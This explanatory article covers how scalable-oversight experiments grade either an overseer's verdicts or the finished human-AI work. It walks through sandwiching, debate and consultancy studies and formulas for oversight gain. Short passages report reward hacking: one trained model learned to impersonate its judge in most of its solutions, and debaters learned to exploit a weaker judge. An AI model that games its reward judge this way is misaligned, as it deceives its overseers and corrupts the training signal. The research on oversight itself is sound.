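# Grading the final artifact of a human-AI team versus grading the overseer's verdicts

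## What can be graded when a person oversees an AI's work?

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. Researchers have proposed many methods, such as giving the supervisor an AI assistant or having two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Most experiments that test whether a method helps score either the finished work that a person and a model produce together or the person's judgments of what the model wrote. The two scores are nearly the same on some tasks, but on others a method can raise one and lower the other.

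Suppose the organiser of a tenants' association, who has no legal training, wants to contest a rent increase before a local tribunal and asks a language model for a memo. The model returns four pages that set out the facts, quote the lease on notice periods, cite two earlier rulings and conclude that the landlord gave notice too late. This is the draft, the model's output before anyone changes it. The organiser is the overseer, the person (in some experiments a weaker but trusted model) who checks or steers the model's work. She decides that the facts are right but that the second ruling has nothing to do with notice periods. That assessment is her verdict. A verdict can point out an error, as hers does, or it can be a score or a plain accept or reject. She then replaces the paragraph on the second ruling with one of her own and files the memo. The filed memo is the final artifact, the finished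 work after the overseer has accepted, edited or rewritten the draft.

To score any of this, researchers need someone who knows housing law. A lawyer could compare the organiser's remarks with the draft to check whether the second ruling really was irrelevant and whether she missed a worse fault elsewhere. Or the lawyer could read only the filed memo and grade it as legal work. Either way, the lawyer supplies the reference grade, which is the expert judgment or known answer used as the standard for grading a verdict or an artifact.

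A memo is a free-form task: the answer has to be composed, and there is no fixed list to pick it from.

### Why a direct test is out of reach

Two definitions of scalable oversight are in use, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes both. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training a model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. A lawyer with time to read only one memo in fifty faces the first problem, while a tenant organiser who has all afternoon but knows no law faces the second. The experiments try to imitate the organiser's situation. They also provide most of the evidence, since according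 to *Comprehension Audits* there is no known documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, explained in 2022 why this oversight problem was hard to study by experiment. No system then broadly exceeded human abilities, and existing models differed so much from the ones they worried about that oversight techniques were often unnecessary and cumbersome. Models have since grown much stronger, which eases that difficulty but exposes another. Once a model writes better memos than every lawyer, no lawyer can supply the reference grade, and mistakes that no lawyer can see will not affect any of their grades.

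Games avoid this problem. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, plays better than any human, but the rules of Go determine who won, so nobody has to judge the moves. Some multiple-choice questions partly avoid it too. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) observes that experts specialise ever more narrowly, so a hard question may be beyond any one of them. An expert who cannot give the right answer can still often name options that are definitely wrong, and the paper's statistical estimators use those exclusions to evaluate a model without any known right answers. However, the method needs a set of options to exclude from, so it can't be used to grade a memo.

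### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a stand-in for the test that nobody can run. Researchers pick a task at which a model already outdoes one group of people and still falls short of another. The model sits between the two groups, hence the name sandwiching. (*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that Irving and Askell had prefigured the idea in 2019.)

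Bowman and colleagues describe the three roles. The non-experts understand the task and mean well, but lack some skill or knowledge they need to do it reliably or to check the model. The model has most of the ability the task requires but does not reliably use it. The experts could supervise the model properly and would do so in good faith. In the memo case, these are the organiser, the language model and the housing lawyer.

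The middle role depends on a particular sense of "misaligned". Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a little further training or a few worked examples in the prompt, would make it perform well. A model that is capable in this sense but does badly when someone simply asks it is misaligned. Cotra's example was health advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its training text contained a great deal of knowledge about illness, and she thought it had the potential to give better advice than a sick person would get by asking on Reddit or Facebook. But GPT-3 continued text as a random internet user would, so it did not give good advice by default. The problem is how people who understand less about illness than the model can get its best advice and know that they have succeeded.

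Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, for which no simple formula or hard-coded rule gives an adequate training signal. She doubted that a project counted if researchers could write down an algorithm for what they wanted or train the model without human feedback. Go fails this test because the win-or-loss signal can draw out a program's full playing strength without anyone's judgment, so a Go project would give no practice at the hard part. Her other examples of fuzzy tasks were short computer programs supervised by people who cannot code, long answers in economics or physics supervised by people who know very little of either, and translation between English and French supervised by people fluent in only one of them. All of these are free-form tasks, whereas many later studies use multiple choice.

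The experts stay out of the non-experts' work until the end. In Bowman and colleagues' version, the non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. Non-clinicians eliciting medical advice, for example, may not open a medical journal. The rule reproduces the situation the experiment is meant to model, in which there is no better-informed human to ask. If a lawyer gives the tenant organiser a tip halfway through, the experiment shows only that people with access to lawyers can supervise legal work, which was already clear. The experts review the work at the end, so they catch the mistakes before anyone acts on them.

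The supervisors and the graders should also be kept apart because non-experts reward what looks good to them, and a model can learn to produce that. An early reader of the proposal compared the non-expert and the model to a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but even after centuries of practice, such pairs usually write a much worse contract than an owner who also knew law would. Cotra agreed that work that looks good without being good is a major problem, and that no data from the experts should enter the training. She did not accept that the problem is bound to be hard, since few people had yet tried to solve it.

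### What the original proposal grades

At the end of Cotra's experiment, the experts grade a model, not a filed memo or someone's opinion of a draft. Her examples start by training a model on experts' demonstrations and feedback. Non-experts then try to match that model's performance using some process of their own.

Bowman and colleagues describe this as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try repeatedly to align the model until they believe it performs satisfactorily. The experts then review the resulting model's behavior and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight technique and run the inner loop again, until they can tell whether any technique of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often and how badly it fails. The goal is a technique that people can apply correctly on the first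 attempt, without experts to check the result.

A trained-model grade is the quality of a model after training on the overseers' signals. For the memo, the organiser and her neighbours would correct several hundred drafts, researchers would train the model on the corrections, and the model would then write new memos without correction. Lawyers would compare these with memos from a second copy trained on lawyers' corrections. Both copies start from the same model, so a gap in quality between their memos measures how much worse the training was because the neighbours don't know the law.

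A recent example is *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which the overseer is a weaker model. Experimenters often use a model in place of a human overseer because recruiting and running human participants takes weeks, and a model run takes hours. The stronger model answers a question, the weaker one comments in general terms, for instance that a condition is missing, and the stronger one revises. Before any training, this raised the strong model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 61.6 to 72.1 percent. The higher score is still a grade for finished work, because the model had the critic's help. Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to give its revised answers without being criticized first, and report that its performance improved over successive rounds of training. Only the score after training is a trained-model grade.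 The training also broke Cotra's rule, because it used a criticism only if the revised answer was correct, so known answers determined which of the overseer's signals counted. An overseer working at the edge of human knowledge could not filter criticisms this way.

### How later studies came to grade the team's answer

Aligning a model from scratch twice with people in the loop is a lot of work, so Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways to get a first experiment running. First, they kept the model static. Participants could talk to it but not inspect it or train it further, and they aimed for the best task performance they could get through conversation. Bowman and colleagues argued that success under this restriction is nearly as strong a result as success in the full design, because reliably getting the right behaviour out of a model is enough for some purposes, and the answers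 could probably serve as training data later. Their experiment did not test the forecast about training data. We would also learn little from a failure, since the restriction rules out many strategies that might have worked.

The second relaxation replaced the experts with existing labels, such as the answer key to a set of multiple-choice questions, so nobody had to hire a specialist to mark the results. This left no expert-aligned model to compare with. Bowman and colleagues could cite published estimates of how well human experts answer the same questions, but those don't measure how well the model would do under expert supervision. They regarded both relaxations as temporary, to be dropped once it became clearer which techniques showed promise. They also told participants the right answer after each question, and conceded that this removed one of the main difficulties of oversight, which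 is recognising without an answer key when a method is reliable enough to use.

Without a retrained model or an expert reviewer, only the answer that a person submits after talking to the model can be scored, and that answer is a very small final artifact. People who used the model outscored both the model alone and people alone, so *Confirmation bias* describes the study as a finding about human-AI teams.

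Some later work returns to the free-form task and still grades the team's product. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had non-experts steer a model in writing a requirements document for a website. In their design, an expert who takes no part in the writing evaluates only how well the final document matches what the user wanted. In the large runs, however, a language model with a checklist took the expert's role and another played the user.

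### Studies that grade the judge

In another line of experiments, the overseer only judges. The best-known example is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing positions and a human or a weaker model decides which is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological developments that few of them were likely to know well. In the basic debate set-up, participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again, stating their confidence from 0 to 100 each time. Their choices can be graded against the known truth, but there is no artifact to grade because they don't write anything.

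In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge's position is closer to the tenant organiser's. A stronger model writes a complete solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model, the judge, then rules the solution correct or incorrect, but it cannot repair a faulty program, even if it has clearly identified the fault. Test cases and hidden solutions show whether the ruling was right.

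Elasky and colleagues care about the overseer's verdict because it could serve as a reward in training. They argue that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But even if the verdicts score well, the model trained on them may not. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which training against a weaker judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

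| Graded object | What researchers record | Who or what supplies the reference grade | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The overseer's acceptance, rejection, score or stated error for each draft | An expert who judges the same draft, or a known answer | The overseer can tell good drafts from bad ones |
| Final artifact | The finished work, after any editing | An expert who marks the work, or an answer key | The person and the model together produce good work, whichever of them made it good |
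| Trained model | The model's own output after training on the overseers' signals | Experts, who compare it with a model trained under their supervision, or a test with known answers | The overseers' signals were good enough to train on |

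## Why do the two grades agree on multiple-choice questions and part on free-form work?

A lawyer can grade either the tenant organiser's remarks on the model's draft or the memo the organiser files, and the two marks may be far apart. If the organiser had been choosing between two answers to a question, the marks would have been identical, because rejecting one answer selects the other. When she decides that a draft memo is wrong, she still has to work out how to fix it.

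### Two options and four

Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions and gets 60 right. An overseer reviews each answer, accepting 54 of the 60 right ones and rejecting 30 of the 40 wrong ones, so 84 of her verdicts are correct. Because there are only two options, rejecting one selects the other. Her 30 correct rejections therefore produce right answers and her 6 mistaken rejections produce wrong ones, so the final answers also score 84, and judge accuracy equals team accuracy.

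If every question now has four options and her verdicts stay the same, she still has 84 correct verdicts, but each correct rejection leaves three candidates. If she knows nothing about them, she picks the right one about one time in three, so her 30 correct rejections yield about 10 right answers. The team scores 64, only four points above the model alone. If she can also rule out one wrong candidate each time, she gets about 15 right answers and the team scores 69. The two grades match again only if she finds the right answer after every correct rejection.

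With four options, the grades can even rank two overseers in opposite orders. A more suspicious overseer might reject all 40 wrong answers but also 12 of the 60 right ones. She would have 88 correct verdicts, four more than her colleague. But if she too guesses blindly after each rejection, her team would score about 61, lower than her colleague's team. That score comes from the 48 right answers she accepted and about 13 lucky guesses.

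On a multiple-choice question, a right final answer implies a right verdict, since the overseer must have either accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one. The team's score therefore can't exceed the verdict score, and the two differ only when the overseer correctly rejects an answer and then picks another wrong one. Overseers rarely have to guess blindly after a rejection, because the knowledge that made them doubt one option often helps them judge the others. This keeps the two grades close on most multiple-choice tests.

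### What an overseer can do with a free-form draft

When the organiser rejects the memo's paragraph on the second ruling, no other paragraph replaces it. Her rejection may be correct, but it produces no artifact. She can stop there or do more, and the two grades measure different parts of what she does.

| What the overseer does | What a verdict grade records | What a final-artifact grade records |
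|---|---|---|
| Accepts the draft | Whether the draft deserved acceptance | The model's work, unchanged |
| Rejects the draft and stops | Whether the draft deserved rejection | Nothing, since there is no finished work |
| Asks the model for a new draft | Whether the old draft deserved rejection | The new draft, if she accepts it |
| Edits the draft | The faults she names, if she names any | A mixture of the model's text and hers |
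| Rewrites the work herself | Whether the old draft deserved rejection | Mostly her own skill |

Sometimes the best outcome is for the overseer to reject the work and stop, as when a memo would have misled the tribunal. But a researcher who grades only finished work has to decide whether to score the missing memo as zero or leave it out of the average, and that decision can affect the result more than anything the overseer did.

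An overseer who asks for a new draft is relying on the model again. If the model writes a good memo six times in ten, and its mistakes are unrelated from one draft to the next, the new draft will also be good about six times in ten. But a model that has misunderstood housing law will probably make the same mistake again.

With fixed options, a correct verdict always produces a correct answer, but this need not hold when the overseer can edit the work. The organiser might delete the paragraph on the second ruling because the memo is too long, without noticing that the ruling is irrelevant. The memo improves, but she has made no verdict to credit. Or she might correctly point out that the ruling is irrelevant and then replace the paragraph with a false statement of the law. Her mistaken objections also do less harm than on a multiple-choice test, where rejecting the right option always produces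 a wrong answer. A sound paragraph that she needlessly rewrites may still be sound.

The amount of editing is a poor guide to how much the work improved. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) followed people as they revised abstracts of scientific papers and counted an average of 300 edit actions per session. The AI-written abstracts started out better structured than the human-written ones but less coherent overall. Revision did not remove these differences or improve the quality of the final abstracts.

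In everyday use, many overseers never edit the model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer of a deployed model is often a person deciding whether to accept its answer, in which case the verdict is the only oversight.

### An early experiment with four options

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified sandwiching experiment with four-option questions. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic dialogue assistant, which is weak by today's standards. Half of them answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which need specialised knowledge. The other half answered reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, which uses short stories of about 5,000 words. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question, so they had to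 rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

The researchers hired ten people, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. The researchers kept four people per task in the final analysis. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked plainly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
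| Model alone, best condition | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Vote of the four people with models | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The model alone did best when it wrote 20 separate lines of reasoning for each question and a second model chose the one it rated highest. On MMLU, the model also saw five questions with their answers first. People working with the model still scored about ten points higher on both tasks.

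The scores are for submitted answers, but each submitted letter was also the participant's judgment of what the model had told them. Participants had no single draft to accept or reject. On MMLU, they exchanged about 11 turns with the model per question and cleared the conversation twice on average. Some checked whether the model would contradict itself by asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question and clearing the conversation in between. Participants learned to trust its facts and distrust its arithmetic. Because they questioned it in so many ways, we can't tell from the data how often a participant caught a specific wrong answer.

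Participants also stated how confident they were, which comes closer to a separate verdict. On MMLU, the model's help raised their accuracy by 18 points and their average confidence by 26 points, from 54 to 80 percent. Their calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, doubled from 6 to 12. On QuALITY, it fell from 17 to 7. Even when the combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right only 81 percent of the time. So on MMLU, people gave better answers with the model but became worse at judging how far to trust those answers.

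The two people excluded from the analysis had done very well without help. One scored 84 percent on MMLU, where the other four averaged 57, and one scored 89 percent on timed QuALITY, where the others averaged 49. Both beat the model's best condition. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the pair they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They dropped both because sandwiching needs participants who lack something the model can supply. They acknowledged that this created a selection effect, which makes it harder to see cases where the model's help does nothing.

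The exclusions show how easily a person's own skill affects a team's grade. Working alone, each of the two excluded participants outscored the average person working with the model. If the trivia expert had ignored the model and answered from memory, the result would have been recorded as a human-AI team scoring 84 percent, with no oversight involved. Keeping everyone would have raised the unaided MMLU average from 57.2 to about 62.6, and the size of the model's apparent contribution would have depended on whom the researchers hired. This problem is worse on free-form work, because a skilled participant can discard the draft and write the whole thing.

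### Two-option questions with weaker models as judges

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) replaced the human participants with weaker language models and reported the judge's accuracy. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine question sets covering reading comprehension, mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. If a question had more than two options, they kept the right answer and one wrong answer chosen at random.

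Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest of the four Google and OpenAI models in the study, did the arguing, and all four took turns as judge. In debate, two copies defended opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, a single copy defended one answer while the judge asked it questions, and the researchers assigned it the right answer half the time. They compared both with a judge who answered the question directly. On the reading tasks, the debaters could see the source article and the judge could not, though the judge could check whether a quoted passage was genuine.

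Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task, but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues considered consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant had to argue for a falsehood half the time. Debate did less well when compared with a judge answering alone. On the reading tasks, it helped every judge except the weakest, but a judge who could read the article did better still. On the text questions where judge and debaters had the same information, GPT-3.5 gained from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse than it did alone. Adding debate rounds made no significant difference.

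A judge who picks one of two answers gives a verdict and produces an answer in one act, so the study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues and Bowman's MMLU experiment record the same kind of result. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues describe Bowman's set-up as close to a version of their own consultancy. Bowman's group reported the performance of a human-model team and Kenton's reported the accuracy of a judge, but both scored a chosen option against an answer key.

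In that version, which they call open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it believes. They also ran open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and its opponent has to defend the other. The models chose the correct answer on 88 percent of the reading questions, 84 percent of the other text questions and 71 percent of the questions with images. A judge who always accepted the chosen answer would have matched those scores without checking anything.

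Judges in open consultancy were as easily convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Judges in open debate did slightly worse when the first debater was right but much better when it was wrong, so they had a higher hit rate (the share of faulty answers that the overseer marks as faulty). Yet on the reading tasks, open consultancy had the higher overall accuracy, because most of the chosen answers were right and judges were usually correct to agree. So even where the verdict and the artifact share one score, that score can favour the set-up with less effective checking.

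Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge itself made a logical error. Often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use it. The judge's chosen letter can't show this failure, because it would be the same if no debater had mentioned the flaw.

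### What later debate experiments changed

Carro and colleagues changed how to measure what the judge already knew, using each person's choice before the debate as the baseline. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate but did not improve after consultancy. Each item still had two options, so the judge's choice was still both the verdict and the answer.

Other researchers stopped assigning sides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two expert models start from their own independent answers and work through their disagreements together while a weaker judge consults them. Elasky and colleagues also leave their critic free to agree. They stopped grading the judge's rulings by plain accuracy, because a judge that always gives the same verdict can score well on it.

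The largest change was to train models on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker, fixed Gemini model judged whether each final answer was correct, and its verdicts were the reward. In the debate version, the model in training also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge ruled. The researchers kept the true answers out of training and used them only to grade the judge's verdicts and the trained model's solutions.

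Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less accurate and the solutions got worse, so both grades fell even as the reward kept rising. The model had learned to impersonate the judge in its solutions, and was doing so in about 90 percent of them by 30 percent of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the true answers supplied the reward. In early runs with no word limit, the critic's objections grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments.

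These solutions are free-form, but the grade covers only the final number. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning. A judge who spots a real flaw in the reasoning still has to work out whether the number is wrong, and may have to solve the problem to do it. Similarly, if the tenant organiser finds a bad citation in the memo, she still has to decide whether the landlord gave notice too late.

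### The cost of reference grades

Researchers often use mathematics and programming for these experiments, partly because a computer can check the results. A lawyer has to check legal memos, and the number she has to read depends on which grade the researchers want.

Suppose researchers have 100 draft memos and want to know whether an AI assistant helps 20 overseers find the bad ones. If the overseers only accept or reject, lawyers grade each draft once, and the researchers can reuse those 100 grades for every overseer, with and without the assistant, and for any overseer or assistant they test later. If each overseer can edit all 100 drafts, lawyers must grade up to 2,000 new memos, and more when the researchers test new overseers. Only drafts accepted unchanged keep their old grades. With three lawyers per memo to allow for disagreement, the study needs 300 readings in the first case and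 up to 6,000 in the second.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work expert grading takes. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with model answers, and each question and answer took about an hour to write and verify. The researchers then collected 1,200 responses from six language models to these questions and 40 others on mathematics and reasoning. Three annotators graded every response, for 3,600 judgments. Even with a verified answer in front of them, the annotators reached no usable consensus on 14 percent of the responses, which the researchers dropped. The researchers note that testing more models would have required new rounds of annotation. In a study that grades artifacts, each overseer who edits also adds artifacts to grade, as an extra model would.

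Researchers can save money by having a language model do the grading, but Krumdick and colleagues found that the model graded reliably only when it could answer the question itself or had an expert's answer as a guide. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick the correct one of two responses and measured its agreement with experts on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Using its own answer as a guide, GPT-4o scored 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it could not. With an expert's answer, it scored 0.83 on the questions it could not answer. One good expert answer can therefore support the grading of any number of responses, which would make edited artifacts much cheaper to grade. But Krumdick and colleagues wrote their questions to have unambiguous answers. Two good memos on the same rent increase may cite different rulings and make different arguments, so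 a lawyer's own memo is a less reliable guide.

*AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of video-editing work, includes human-made videos for only some of its 100 tasks because editing is slow and expensive. It also limits cost by using its own automatic grader, whose agreement with human graders was checked on work it had not seen.

Verdict studies avoid most of this work, but only while the drafts stay fixed. If overseers can ask for a new draft, it needs its own grade. When a stronger model comes out, researchers also need new drafts and grades to test whether people can still oversee it. A single grade per draft is enough only for verdicts such as accept or reject. If the organiser writes that the second ruling has nothing to do with notice periods, a lawyer must either have listed the memo's faults in advance or check her claim separately. The same goes for every new objection from the other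 19 overseers.

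## How much of a good final artifact is owed to oversight?

Suppose a lawyer grades 100 memos that tenant organisers filed with a model's help and finds that 78 are good. Many of those were probably good before any organiser edited them, so to find out what the organisers added, the lawyer also has to grade the model's unedited drafts. The drafts' grade is the model-alone baseline, and the oversight gain is the final artifact's grade minus that baseline. If 65 of the drafts were good, the gain is 13 memos. If 80 were good, the gain is -2, so the organisers made the memos worse overall.

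### A model of delegating and checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model that splits a figure like 78 into its parts. In the model, a worker either does a task herself or delegates it to an AI system and checks the output, with as much effort as she thinks worthwhile. If she delegates everything, the probability that the finished work is right is

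p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

Here p_a is the probability that the AI's output is right, p_w is the probability that the worker gets the task right when she does it herself, and φ is her hit rate, the probability that she detects an error when there is one. The first term covers outputs that were right from the start, and the second covers wrong ones, which end up right only if she notices the error and then does the task correctly herself.

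In their illustrations, Huang and colleagues set the AI's accuracy, p_a, at 0.65 and the worker's, p_w, at 0.75. Out of 100 tasks, the AI gets 65 right and 35 wrong. If the worker catches half of the errors and redoes those tasks, she gets about 13 of them right, which brings the total to 78, compared with 75 if she had worked alone. The total would be 91 if she caught every error, but it would fall below 75 if she caught fewer than about 38 percent of them.

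The gain of 13 is a product of three numbers, and we can't work out each one from the final grade. A person who catches half of the errors and fixes three-quarters of those adds as much as a person who catches three-quarters and fixes half of those. Because the numbers are multiplied, a non-expert who can fix few of the errors they catch adds little, even if they catch them all. This matters for sandwiching experiments, which recruit people who lack the skill in question. If the organiser could write a good memo from scratch only one time in five, catching every bad draft would raise the score from 65 to just 72.

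For simplicity, the model assumes that the worker never flags a right answer as wrong. It also assumes that when she finds an error, she starts again, with a chance of success that doesn't depend on what the AI wrote. But an organiser who dislikes one paragraph of a memo usually keeps the rest. Huang and colleagues consider a version in which the worker reuses part of the AI's output, but the reuse only reduces the effort of correcting it and doesn't change the chance that the correction succeeds.

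Their extension to continuous quality is closer to editing. A legal memo, one of their examples, can be partly right, so they replace the two probabilities of success with expected quality on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average draft scores 0.65, it falls short by 0.35. The worker notices the shortfall with probability φ and then makes up a fraction p_w of it. The formula and the answer of 0.78 stay the same, but p_w now measures her ability to repair a draft, which is a different skill from writing one. The organiser may be unable to write a legal memo but still able to delete a ruling that has nothing to do with her case.

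Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real records. Their example uses one clinician's 38 cases from a dataset in which clinicians read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. A reading counts as a success only if it matches the experts on all 14 conditions. The AI alone succeeded in 36.8 percent of cases, the clinician alone in 44.7 percent, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5 percent. Solving the formula for φ gives 0.093, so the clinician seems to have caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors.

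However, nobody observed the clinician catching an error. The estimate is based only on graded final work and the assumption that the clinician would redo a flagged case as well as an unaided one. The difference between 36.8 and 39.5 percent is a single case, 15 successes out of 38 compared with 14 for the AI alone. The clinician may have caught only two or three of the AI's 24 errors, or may have noticed most of them and corrected one.

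Huang and colleagues also dropped the cases in which a clinician had overridden a correct AI output, because their model doesn't account for them. These made up 4.9 percent of all cases. If this clinician's share was similar, including them would turn a gain of 2.6 points into a loss of about 2.4. Huang and colleagues offer the exercise to illustrate how to connect data to the model, and don't claim that it validates the model.

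### Adding false alarms and failed repairs

The dropped cases are false alarms, and a fuller account has to include them. It should also separate the skill of repairing a draft from the skill of doing the task alone. The formula below extends Huang and colleagues' model in both ways. It does not come from their paper, and it uses five quantities:

- a is the share of the model's drafts that are acceptable, which is also the model-alone baseline.
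- h is the overseer's hit rate, the same quantity as φ.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable drafts that she marks as faulty.
- r is the repair rate, the share of correctly flagged faulty drafts that she turns into acceptable work.
- k is the damage rate, the share of wrongly flagged acceptable drafts that her editing makes unacceptable.

The share of final artifacts that are acceptable is then

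Q = a(1 − fk) + (1 − a)hr

An acceptable draft becomes unacceptable only if the overseer flags it by mistake and then spoils it, which happens with probability fk. A faulty draft becomes acceptable only if she flags and repairs it, which happens with probability hr. The gain from oversight is the probability that the final artifact is acceptable minus the baseline a, which equals (1 − a)hr − afk. If f is zero and r equals the worker's unaided success rate, this reduces to Huang and colleagues' formula.

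Suppose a hypothetical Team A starts with 1,000 drafts, 500 of them acceptable. The overseers flag 400 of the 500 faulty drafts, a hit rate of 0.8, but successfully repair only 100 of them. They also mistakenly flag 50 of the acceptable drafts and spoil 5 of those. The team ends up with 495 plus 100, or 595, good artifacts out of 1,000.

Team B works on the same mix of drafts and misses more faults, but its overseers are good editors. Team C works with a stronger model whose drafts are acceptable nine times in ten, and the remaining faults are harder to spot.

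| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable drafts (a) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hit rate (h) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Repair rate (r) | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Damage rate (k) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of correct verdicts | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.875 |
| Final artifact (Q) | 0.595 | 0.675 | 0.9005 |
| Oversight gain | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.0005 |

Team B's verdicts are much worse than Team A's, but its finished work is better. It flags only 200 faulty drafts, compared with Team A's 400, but it repairs 180 of them. A researcher who graded only the artifacts would conclude that Team B had the better oversight method, even if its work was better only because it hired people who write well.

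Team C has the best artifacts by a wide margin, but its overseers contribute almost nothing to them. They miss four faults in five, and out of 10,000 drafts they repair 50 and spoil 45. Comparing Team C's 0.9005 with Team A's 0.595, without a baseline for either, would wrongly suggest that the stronger model came with much better oversight.

### What happens to flagged answers in practice

In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44 percent of the errors that researchers had planted in the ratings, with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. These figures are close to the invented ones for Team B as a checker. But the experts rarely revised their own ratings afterwards, so unlike Team B they often noticed a problem without acting on it.

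When models revise answers, repair rates are often low. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) had language models reconsider their answers to mathematics and science questions, either alone or after seeing the answers of other copies. Across 14 combinations of model, question set and method, between 53 and 94 percent of the changed answers were wrong. They counted any changed answer as a detection, so these figures leave out errors that a model noticed but left alone.

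Even a low repair rate can produce a gain if most of the first answers are wrong. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, first got 37 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems right. After debate it got 45 percent right, even though about 84 percent of the answers it changed were still wrong. In the formula, 1 − a was large, and there were few right answers to spoil.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, measured something close to the oversight gain. They gave people and models an existing answer to keep or revise, and subtracted the share of harmful revisions from the share of beneficial ones. When people revised, the difference was zero or positive for nearly every source of answers, including models that had outperformed them on the first attempt. When models revised each other's ratings of film reviews, it was almost always negative. The people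 were non-experts, but two of the three tasks had a fixed set of answers, so it's unclear whether they would do as well on a memo.

The most complete set of counts comes from a small experiment without human overseers. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad math problems, and it got 52 right. A reviewer accepted or rejected each solution and wrote a critique of the ones it rejected, which Flash-Lite then revised once. The reviewer was Flash-Lite itself in one condition and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in another. The reviewers never saw the correct answers.

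| | Flash-Lite reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Rejected wrong answers repaired | 9 of 41 | 12 of 27 |
| Rejected right answers spoiled | 3 of 18 | 0 of 1 |
| Final answers right, out of 100 | 58 | 64 |

Flash-Lite caught far more errors as a reviewer, but gpt-oss-20b's reviews led to better final answers. Tanveer acknowledges that the difference between 58 and 64 could easily be chance with only 100 problems. The improvement from 52 to 64 is statistically significant. About 16 percent of gpt-oss-20b's reviews ran into a usage limit and were counted as acceptances, so its true hit rate may be higher than the table shows.

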